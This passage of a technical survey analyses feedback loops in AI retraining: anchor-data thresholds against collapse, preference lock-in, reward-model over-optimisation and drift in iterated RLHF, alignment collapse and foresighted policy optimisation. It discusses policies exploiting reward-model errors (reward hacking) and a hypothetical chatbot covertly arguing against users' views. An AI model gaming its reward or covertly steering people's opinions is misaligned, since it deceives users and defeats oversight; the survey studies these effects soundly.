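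These results assume that the synthetic data follow the model's own probabilities. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) also allows for a sampling temperature T, a common setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, so a low temperature favours the more likely outputs even without human choices. Near an even split between two outputs, the temperature multiplies deviations by 1/T, so the loop gain is (1 − α)/T. At T = 0.5, the developer therefore needs α above 0.5 to keep the split even. With α = 0.25, the loop can end up at about 85/15 even if the real data are split 50/50.

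Marchi and colleagues also include training errors. For the remaining error to fall like 1/n, where n is the number of possible outputs, their bound requires the ratio of human to synthetic data to grow faster than n^2.5. That ratio would be enormous for a language model. But the bound gives a sufficient condition, so a particular loop may need far less human data.

### Mixing in data compared with a KL penalty

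A KL penalty also keeps the model near a fixed reference, and for small reward differences it can have nearly the same effect as mixing. In the example with two outputs, when A's edge is 0.1, κ = 1 gives A a share of 52.5%, the same as α = 0.5. When the edge is 10, A's share rises to 99.995% under the penalty but only to 75% under mixing, because half of the training data are still split evenly.

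With a KL penalty, retraining can therefore remove harmful outputs almost completely if the reward is right, but it can also remove valuable rare outputs if the reward is wrong. Mixing in fixed data guarantees that both kinds of output keep a minimum share.

The two methods also differ over repeated rounds. If the reward and reference stay fixed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the same in every round, so a reward error doesn't build up. With mixing, the effects of human choices compound until the fixed data balances them. Both methods need a fixed reference, because a reference that changes every round slows the compounding but doesn't stop it, as the loop gain for the KL penalty showed.

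### Below the threshold

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a loop with finite K always converges when α is above zero but no higher than 1 − 1/K. In the example where the reference lacks A, such a loop can have more than one equilibrium but still converges from every starting point. With only two outputs, such a loop always converges, because raising A's share in one round never lowers its share in the next, so the share keeps moving in one direction until it settles. This argument doesn't rule out cycles when there are three or more outputs.

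The threshold may be stricter than necessary in many cases, because 1 − 1/K approaches 1 as K grows, yet any positive α can be enough when K is infinite. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Hilbert projective metric, which measures how much the ratio between two models' probabilities varies across outputs. With infinite K, picking multiplies both models' probabilities for an output by the same Q(x), apart from an overall constant for each model. Picking therefore leaves the variation in the ratio unchanged, and the anchor then reduces it. With finite K, H depends on the model's other outputs in a more complicated way, and the factors no longer cancel.

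Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a condition that doesn't depend on K. If all rewards lie between −τ and τ and people's preferences stay fixed, the loop contracts when

α > 1 − 1/(2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ))).

For τ = 0.1, the condition is α > 0.873, which is less demanding than the threshold of 0.9375 for K = 16, so it settles part of the open range when people's preferences are weak. For τ = 1, the condition is α > 0.993, so it helps only if K is at least 139.

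Loops can also stay balanced in practice without meeting either condition. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, the model generated 50,000 images per round and the simulated picker kept 2,500. If each image appeared in one comparison, K was 20 and the threshold was 0.95, but real data made up only two thirds of the training set.

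## What if people's preferences change with the model?

The threshold of 1 − 1/K for anchor data assumes that people's preferences stay the same from round to round. If their preferences shift towards what the model shows them, the model's output distribution is no longer enough to work out the next round, and the state has to include those preferences too. Wei and colleagues analyse such a loop, in which the model learns from people's choices and people gradually come to like what the model produces.

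### Two updates that feed each other

A feature map φ represents each output x as a vector of length 1, whose entries might measure how formal or humorous a text is. People's preferences form a vector w_t in the same space, with length at most 1. The reward of x is the dot product w_t · φ(x). It lies between −1 and 1, and is highest for outputs with the features people currently favour.

People pick among K candidates by the same rule as before, except that each reward is multiplied by τ, the sharpness of their choices. An output with a reward of 1 beats an output with a reward of 0 in 73% of direct comparisons at τ = 1, and in over 99% at τ = 5. One round then consists of two updates:

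p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − λ) · w_t + λ · φ̄(p_{t+1})

The first equation is the same as before, except that the picking factor H_t now depends on the current preferences. In the second, φ̄(p_{t+1}) is the average of φ over the new model's outputs. In each round, people close a fraction λ, the adaptation rate, of the gap between their preferences and that average.

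### How an early lead decides the winner

Without an anchor, every possible output has its own collapsed equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and people's preferences exactly match that output's features. Wei and colleagues prove that each of these equilibria attracts nearby states, as long as no other output has identical features. They call this winner lock-in.

The theorem only covers cases where one output is already close to dominating. If the outputs have unrelated features, that output must start with more than seven eighths of the probability, and people's preferences must already be close to it. But an output with a smaller lead can also come to dominate.

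Suppose a model produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and A and B have unrelated features. People start with a reward of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so with τ = 1 they would choose B in 55% of direct comparisons. Let K be very large. If preferences were fixed, B would eventually take over. With λ = 0.1, A's share falls to 73% over four rounds, but by then people prefer A because they have been seeing mostly A, and it goes on to take over completely. With λ = 0.01, preferences change too slowly to prevent this shift to B, which passes A in round eight and eventually takes over.

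### How much reference data guarantees a single equilibrium?

With enough reference data, the two updates together are a contraction, so the model and the preferences converge to the same equilibrium from every start. Wei and colleagues prove this when

(1 − α)(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p limits how much the distribution of picks changes when the model changes, and L_w limits how much it changes when preferences change. The factor of 2 appears because the average features can move up to twice as far as the model moves in total variation distance.

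At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the sum is 357 and α, the share of reference data in every training set, must be above 0.9972. At most 28 of every 10,000 examples can therefore be picks, compared with 72 under the earlier condition for fixed preferences.

These constants are much larger than necessary. If preferences move by a distance d, each reward times τ changes by at most τd, and this changes the distribution of picks by at most τd/2. So τ/2 can replace L_w. The earlier argument about pairing two models' candidates shows that K can replace L_p. The condition then becomes

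α > 1 − 1/(K + τ).

For K = 2 and τ = 1, reference data must make up more than two thirds of the training set, compared with half when preferences are fixed. For K = 4, the threshold rises from 75% to 80%. Changing preferences therefore raise the threshold, but not drastically for small K and moderate τ.

The adaptation rate λ appears in neither version of the condition. A one-number loop shows why. Suppose that the model, once it has adjusted to people's preference w, sits at g · w. Then

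w(t+1) = (1 − λ)·w(t) + λ·g·w(t) = (1 − λ(1 − g))·w(t).

For any λ, w shrinks towards zero if g is between 0 and 1 and grows if g is above 1. Slow adaptation only makes w shrink or grow more slowly. With g = 0.5, halving the deviation takes about 138 rounds at λ = 0.01 and three at λ = 0.5.

### Experiments far beyond the proven limit

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model produced 10,000 images, a simulated user picked 5,000, and the researchers trained the next version on 5,000 images, some picked and some real. They used τ = 5, λ = 0.01 and a very large K.

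Without real images, a user who initially preferred airplanes raised airplanes' share of the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and a user who preferred cats did much the same for cats. With 50% real images, airplanes levelled off at around half of the output. With 90%, the classes stayed nearly even for both users. At τ = 5, the published condition permits about one pick per ten billion training examples, so the loop with 90% real images stayed balanced with about a billion times more picks than that condition permits.

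The runs are a weak test of changing preferences because, with λ = 0.01, the starting preference still accounts for 82% of w after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The two users' preferences were therefore still far apart, although under the theorem they should eventually agree. In a run without real images, raising λ to 0.3 made airplanes take over more slowly. The user first adapted to the mixed output, which weakened the preference for airplanes, and that preference recovered only as airplanes became more common.

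The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on AG News, a collection of news texts about four topics. Without reference data, sports rose to over 90% of the output within ten rounds. Reference data prevented this, but the output still didn't match the theory's prediction. World news made up a quarter of the reference data, and reference data made up 90% of the training set, so world news should have made up at least 22.5% of the output, but it made up only 12%. Raising world news to 44% of the reference data increased its share of the output only to 14%. The theory assumes that training reproduces the mixture of topics exactly, which GPT-2 failed to do even when trained on balanced reference data alone.

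The image generator's results were closer to the theory. The researchers wanted to protect four classes of image from a user who preferred airplanes. They made each class about 24% of the reference data, and made reference data a third of the data in each round. This should guarantee each class at least 8% of the output, however preferences change. After 20 rounds, the four classes' shares were between 8.4% and 11.3%.

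### Populations that respond slowly or late

Retraining that overcorrects can become stable if people adapt gradually. In the earlier example, each version's average answer length missed the 200-word equilibrium by 1.2 times as much as the previous version's, in the opposite direction. If people's demands move only halfway to their new value each round, the factor changes from −1.2 to 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.1. An average length that starts at 300 words then goes to 190 and 201.

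A delay in people's ratings has the opposite effect and can make errors grow. Suppose each retraining corrects the length of a model's answers by 1.5 times the error in the version people rated. If they rated the newest version, answers that are 100 words too long become 50 words too short, then 25 words too long. If they rated the version before it, and both versions are 100 words too long, the next five errors are −50, −200, −125, 175 and 363 words, where negative numbers mean the answers are too short.

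Brown and colleagues' extension of performative prediction to data with a memory is called stateful performative prediction. In the notation of Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, it replaces the map D(θ) with

D_{t+1} = f(D_t, θ_t).

He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, allow more general, nonlinear dynamics. They assume that if the developer kept one model in service, the population would contract towards a single settled distribution by a factor c each round. Let V(t) be an upper bound on the earth mover's distance between the current population and the one that model t would eventually produce. They prove that

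V(t) ≤ c · (V(t−1) + m · ‖θ(t) − θ(t−1)‖),

where m limits how far the settled population moves per unit change in the model. V works like a Lyapunov function that each new release disturbs. If every release changes the model by 1 unit, V settles at no more than m for c = 0.5, but the limit is 9m for c = 0.9. A developer who keeps releasing new models to a slow population is thus always training on data that lag behind.

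One remedy, proposed by He and colleagues, is to take small steps and estimate in advance how each will shift the settled population. If the other constants stay the same, the part of their step limit that depends on c is about 8.5 times smaller at c = 0.9 than at c = 0.5. With small enough steps, the average squared gradient of the long-run loss over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T. Retraining therefore moves towards a model that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best possible model.

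The assumption about the population is too weak to rule out lock-in. Wei and colleagues' users satisfy it with c = 1 − λ, because their preferences would settle if the model stopped changing. But the model keeps learning from their picks, so the loop can still lock in on any of several outputs.

### When the underlying system is unstable

Cai and colleagues study a harder case, in which the developer's policy changes how the system evolves from one step to the next. The state follows

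x(t+1) = A_t · x(t) + B · u(t) + noise,

where u is the controller's action and the distribution of the matrix A_t depends on the policy. One of their examples is a famous investor whose strategy changes how other people trade, and therefore how prices move. After each run of T steps, the developer fits a new policy to the behaviour that the old one induced.

Let ε_t be the sensitivity of A_t to the policy at step t. Retraining converges to a unique stable policy if

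Σ_t ε_t · (ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < μ,

where μ measures the strong convexity of the total cost and the weights ν reflect how large the state can become. This is the small-gain condition again, with sensitivity on the left and curvature on the right. But a change at an early step counts more, because it affects every later one.

If the system is stable on its own, the sum of the sensitivities only has to be small. If it is unstable, early disturbances grow, so the condition can hold only if the early sensitivities are exponentially smaller than the late ones. When disturbances grow by 10% per step over 60 steps, the limit on the first sensitivity is about 3,000 times lower than the limit on the last.

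Cai and colleagues simulated an investor trading ten stocks over 60 days, varying only the order of a fixed set of sensitivities. Retraining converged for every order when the dynamics were stable, but when they were unstable it converged only for ascending order and diverged for descending or random order. A chatbot's users would resemble the unstable case if a habit formed in the first week kept strengthening on its own.

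### Users who hear their own beliefs back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a feedback loop in people's beliefs instead of their tastes. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user takes a new noisy measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines the users' estimates. The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust factor u, and the users multiply the AI's by v. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

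Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies old confidence by the loop gain, (N − 1)uv. If the gain is at most 1, the users' measurements outweigh the early estimates and everyone converges to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the early estimates grows exponentially while confidence from measurements grows only linearly, so later measurements can't correct an early error. In simulations with a gain of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

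With 100 users, the gain exceeds 1 whenever both trust factors are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If the AI instead gives each user a weight of 1/100, the gain is v, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. They acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more as a group grows.

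The researchers also simulated 100 users with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated users held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the users' opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers had told the users how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, so little in the simulation would have kept their opinions different.

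Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied these concepts were. If models pass users' views back to them, this diversity should fall over time, and it should start falling faster when a version trained on newer human data is released.

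The first prediction held for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the diversity of these concepts rose. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for who they were and how they used the site, the effect was negative on all six measures of diversity but statistically significant on only two.

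Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer data, and people may start using it for different tasks. The concepts in people's questions are also a poor guide to what they believe. A student who asks about only one religion for an essay lowers the measured diversity, even if the student's beliefs haven't changed.

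### From opinion shifts to adaptation rates

Experiments that measure opinions directly are better suited to estimating λ. In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a chatbot covertly argues against people's views on a policy whenever the topic comes up, and after eight weeks their opinions have moved by 1 percentage point. In a second group, one openly persuasive conversation moves opinions by 21 points.

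We can turn these figures into adaptation rates by assuming that people start 50 points from the chatbot's position. The covert chatbot closes 2% of that gap in eight weeks. With five releases a year, as at OpenAI, λ would be about 0.026 per round. With Cursor's five-hour rounds, λ would be about 0.00008, so the results for fixed preferences would be a good approximation over a few days. The open conversation closes 42% of the gap, so λ would be 0.42 if one conversation counted as a round and the effect lasted.

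A covert experiment of this kind could underestimate λ for a typical retraining loop. Its chatbot argues against people's views, whereas a model trained on their choices mostly gives them more of what they already like, which they have less reason to resist. The chatbot also argues its position only when the policy comes up in conversation.

Even an exact value of λ wouldn't settle whether the loop is stable, since λ drops out of the condition. It matters more whether people keep drifting or stay attached to their original views. He and colleagues describe a classic model of opinion, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes such an attachment. For a single opinion w and a model at position f, it can be written as

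w(t+1) = (1 − λ − ω)·w(t) + λ·f(t) + ω·w(0),

where ω is the pull of the person's first opinion, which acts as an anchor inside the person. If the model again sits at g · w, the loop no longer runs away as soon as g exceeds 1. It does so only when g exceeds 1 + ω/λ.

A shift of 1 point in eight weeks could mean either that people are drifting slowly, with no attachment to their initial opinions, or that they have a strong attachment and move very little. If they are drifting, they would cover half of the 50 points in about five years. If they are attached, they may already have moved as far as they ever will. In that case, ω is 49 times λ, and the loop stays stable for any positive g below 50. After a year with the same chatbot, the total shift would be about 6 points with slow drift and about 1 point with strong attachment.

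## Does retraining the reward model keep it accurate?

A retraining loop could go wrong even if people's preferences never changed. As training moves the policy away from the answers that people compared, the reward model's estimate of their preferences becomes less reliable. This growing error on the current policy's answers is reward-model drift, and developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons to limit it. Retraining mostly worked in simulations by Wolf and colleagues, but Gauthier and colleagues found conditions in which it reinforces the errors.

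### How over-optimisation works

In over-optimisation, a policy trained hard against a fixed reward model keeps scoring higher on that model, while the true quality of its answers rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge, whose scores counted as true quality by definition. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

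Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are positive constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. With invented values of a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 3.7 when d is about 7.4, and is back to zero when d is about 20. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. Lowering b to 0.4 in this example raises the peak from 3.7 to 6.3.

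Gao and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to two kinds of error. The first is random noise, because choosing answers with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, answers that score 4 points above the mean are on average only 3 points better in true quality. Simple noise slows the improvement but can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model is also wrong in a new way about answers unlike its training data. For instance, it may have learnt that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but stops being true at some length.

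Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve gold scores at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation occurs with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's evaluations in place of true quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

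Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, no policy can beat the starting one by more than

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the limit grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

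The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Once the KL divergence passes log(1 + 2pM), the limit stops rising, and further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

### Why fresh labels should help, and why they might not

New comparisons give the reward model data on the kind of answers the policy now gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited labels on the starting model's answers may not lead to the best policy, because the trained policy gives different answers. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers, so it needs no new labels. In the paper's experiments, this led to better policies than standard training.

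Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k. In the example above, with d = 7.4, one round gives 3.7, two give 6.3 and four give 8.8, so the third and fourth rounds together add only as much as the second. Retraining doesn't change the constant a, so it doesn't remove the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction and expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

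The simplest reason to doubt that retraining keeps the reward model accurate is that the policy keeps changing. Gauthier and colleagues split the reward model's score r into true quality U plus an error ε. Training raises the sum without distinguishing between the two. By the time new labels have corrected the scores for one kind of overrated answer, the policy may have shifted to another kind that the labels don't cover.

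The labels may also fail to show what is wrong. If a model's better answers also tend to contain an unwanted bias, a comparison doesn't show whether the rater preferred an answer for its quality or its bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that iterated RLHF couldn't fully remove such a bias without lowering the quality of the answers.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

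Wolf and colleagues tested retraining directly. Their gold judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward models were Pythia models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the judge compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same base checkpoint and optimised the policy against it with almost no KL penalty. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

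Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences for every method that restarted the policy from its base, however the method combined data or reward models. The gap between the reward model's average score and the judge's narrowed from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When the researchers compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, they found a mismatch that the averages had partly hidden, and it grew again at high divergence in every round.

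Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, worked less well but still far better than a single round. By round four the pool was four times as large as either alternative, so its size may explain much of its advantage.

Round four had no more new comparisons than round one, so the newest comparisons alone must have helped so much because they covered the right answers. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues also suggests that quantity matters little, since with p = 1, quadrupling 1,000 comparisons raises it by only 9%. But the limit assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about quality, whereas in later rounds the pairs come from a policy that has already improved.

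Combining reward models helped less than pooling the data. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling the data.

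The choice of starting policy mattered most for avoiding severe over-optimisation. Restarting from the base policy in every round was the most reliable option. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which gives reinforcement learning fewer different answers to learn from. Starting from a blend of the old starting policy and the latest one gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

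Continuing from the latest policy did worst, even though it is the option closest to the calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which distances add up over rounds. Their formula is consistent with this result. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a round that covers a distance of 25 ends at −2.7, so two such rounds end at about −5.5. Each round adds a gain if it stops in time and a loss if it goes too far. Restarting from the base prevents losses from accumulating, but it discards whatever the last policy learnt that can't be relearnt from the reward model.

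### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues treat retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model, with parameters φ. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective, its average score minus the KL penalty, and let C(θ, φ) be the reward model's loss on the answers the policy produces. For each policy, the reward model settles at the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise C. The policy's long-run objective is then

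F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Changing θ affects F directly and also through the next reward model. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

To find the last factor, note that the slope ∂C/∂φ is zero at φ*(θ) for every θ. Its total rate of change with θ must therefore also be zero:

C_φφ · (dφ*/dθ) + C_φθ = 0, so dφ*/dθ = −C_φφ⁻¹ · C_φθ.

Here C_φφ is the curvature of the reward model's loss, and C_φθ describes how a change in the policy alters the pull of the data on the reward model. Substituting gives

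dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) · C_φφ⁻¹ · C_φθ.

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which PPO follows and which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which the paper calls parameter steering, accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model. Standard iterated RLHF leaves out the second term, so training can keep moving the policy towards the reward model's errors while the resulting data keep those errors in place. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

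### Accurate and misleading

A one-number version of their simplest model shows how this happens. Let y be the amount of detail in an answer, and let its true quality be

U(y) = 10 · e^(−0.3(y − 3)²),

which is highest at y = 3. The reward model can only draw a straight line through zero, r(y) = w · y. The policy gives the same answer y every time and pays a penalty of 0.1y², which acts like a KL penalty. For a fixed w, its best answer is y = w/0.2. Given the policy's answer, the best fit for the reward model is w = U(y)/y.

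Both conditions hold at y ≈ 4.67 and w ≈ 0.93. The reward model then predicts a quality of 4.35 for the policy's answer, which is exactly right. But for the best possible answer, y = 3, the reward model predicts 2.8 when the true quality is 10. Reward-model drift, measured on the current policy's answers, is zero, so more labels on those answers would change nothing.

One accurate score doesn't give the policy the direction in which quality improves. At y = 4.67, the reward model's line slopes upwards while true quality is falling steeply. The usual policy gradient is zero there, because the penalty balances the upward slope. The steering term is about −5.3, because giving slightly less detail would improve the labels and the next reward model would give higher scores. A policy that followed the full gradient would settle at y ≈ 2.9, with a quality of 9.97.

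Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it would still be the best fit to the answers of the policy trained on it. But in this example, w = 0.93 is performatively stable and the policy still gets less than half the available quality.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result in many dimensions. If the reward model is linear and learns in small enough steps, each update only rescales its weights, so the policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's random starting weights. Under their conditions, the policy converges to a point beyond the best one on that line. In their simulation, only three of the answers' 50 dimensions affected quality. Standard training increasingly used the other 47, and true quality fell.

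The steering term helps only to the extent that the labels are accurate. In the one-number example, training on the full gradient maximises U(y) − 0.1y², where U is whatever the raters report. If raters overvalue detail, a policy trained this way will provide too much of it.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Computing the steering term exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix. The paper's practical method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), replaces the matrix with a constant and considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a reward model trained on direct quality scores, the correction is

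−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. An answer that the reward model overrates loses points, and loses more if retraining would easily change its score.

This still needs the true quality U, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered one answer's score relative to another's, the reward model had probably overrated the first answer. In the language-model experiment, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

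The version of FPO with access to U was tested on a ten-dimensional toy problem. The reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples over 4,000 rounds. Under standard training, quality rose at first, but the policy then drifted away from the best answer, while under FPO it converged to that answer.

Other experiments changed the reward model instead of the policy's objective. Widening its layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse under standard training. Enlarging the store of samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping every sample from the start brought standard training close to the best answer.

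For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. In each step the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, the reward model's scores (with or without a correction) determined the winner, and the policy learnt to imitate it. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B took the place of human raters. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

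| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the simulated rater, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without that access, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first row overstates what a developer could achieve, because the method used the rater's judgments of all eight answers to choose one. The second row is realistic, but it shows only a small lead, with a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test and ties in nearly half the comparisons.

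The simulated rater is also an odd stand-in for people. It gave higher scores to answers whose words it assigned higher probability, so its "true quality" measured how much an answer sounded like the original Llama model. FPO may therefore have scored higher partly because it kept the policy close to where it started. A comparison with the untrained model would have helped to settle this, but the published results don't include one.

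### Speed and curvature

The full gradient treats the reward model as already settled, a shortcut called time-scale separation. In the one-number example, whether the loop settles depends on this separation. If the policy takes small steps and the reward model refits completely after each one, y moves smoothly to 4.67. It also reaches 4.67 if the policy adapts quickly and the reward model learns slowly. But if each optimises fully in turn, the loop gain near the equilibrium is about 5.7, and a policy that starts at y = 4.6 moves to 5.0, then 2.8, then 17.5. Separating the speeds makes the loop settle but does not improve the equilibrium it reaches.

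None of the experiments updates the policy and reward model at the assumed speeds. In the neural-network toy, the policy takes 15 steps between reward model updates. In the Llama experiment, both models update once every four prompts. Wolf and colleagues alternate between the models, training each for a long time, which resembles the unstable case, although pooled data and restarts limit how much one round can disrupt the next. They note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy PPO produces, so the convergence theorem for performative prediction doesn't cover their loop.

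The other assumption is that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Without it, φ*(θ) may not be well defined and C_φφ may have no inverse. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during training in the toy neural-network example. The curvature was negative in some direction at every point, with a lowest value of −10.2. They also found that replacing the matrix with a constant hardly changed the direction of the correction (the average cosine similarity was 0.956). This suggests that the constant is a reasonable substitute for the matrix in the correction formula, but the formula's justification relies on strong convexity, which did not hold here.

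In the Llama experiment, only the reward model's last layer was trainable, so its loss was convex, and a small penalty on the weights would make it strongly convex. When developers train the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the loss is not guaranteed to be convex.

### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest. The biggest differences are in what each loop remembers:

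| | Wolf and colleagues, best method | Gauthier and colleagues, neural-network toy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | All comparisons so far | Latest 50 samples |
| Reward model starts each round from | A fixed checkpoint | The previous reward model |
| Policy starts each round from | A fixed checkpoint | The previous policy |
| Number of rounds | 4 | 4,000 |

When either group made its design more like the other's, its results also became more like the other's. Wolf and colleagues could not recover good performance when they continued from an over-optimised policy. Gauthier and colleagues nearly eliminated the collapse by keeping all the data.

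Old data help because they contain answers that the current policy no longer gives. In the one-number example, suppose the reward model could fit curves and still had labels for y = 2, 3 and 4. It would then predict that quality falls beyond 3, and the false equilibrium at 4.67 would disappear. A straight line can't represent this however many labels it has, so the reward model's capacity matters as well as the data it keeps. Varied answers help for the same reason. Wolf and colleagues' policy wrote two different answers to each of 1,000 instructions, whereas the samples in the one-number example bunched more tightly around a single point as training went on.

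It is harder to tell whether a reward model has enough capacity in real systems. A 70-million-parameter reward model learnt to follow a judge a hundred times its size fairly well, but that judge was a language model with a fixed scoring rule, and people's judgements may be harder to represent. People's judgements can also be wrong, and Gao and colleagues point out that experiments that treat a judge's scores as correct leave out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

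Wolf and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for a laboratory that retrains every few weeks, keeps its old comparisons and restarts from a fixed base, although four rounds are too few to reveal a slow drift. A loop like Cursor's, which updated the latest model every few hours on its newest data, is closer to the conditions in which Gauthier and colleagues saw collapse. Its developers would need to check the reward on answers the current model no longer gives, because the reward can be perfectly accurate on current answers even at a bad equilibrium.

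## Can Lyapunov constraints or feedback controllers make the training updates safe?

Training may exploit an error in the reward model before a check finds it. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent the resulting damage by keeping the policy within a safety limit throughout training. Researchers in this field, who mostly work on robots, have used Lyapunov functions to prove that certain updates keep the policy within that limit. RLHF developers have used a simpler tool from control engineering, a feedback controller that adjusts a penalty during training.

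### A limit on total cost

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states. In state x, the agent takes action a with probability π(a|x), collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on x and a. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit C on the average total. The agent has to find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

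E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ C,

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps until the episode ends. For a robot, the cost might be 1 for each collision, and C the average number of collisions per trip that its owner will tolerate. Individual trips can still go over the limit.

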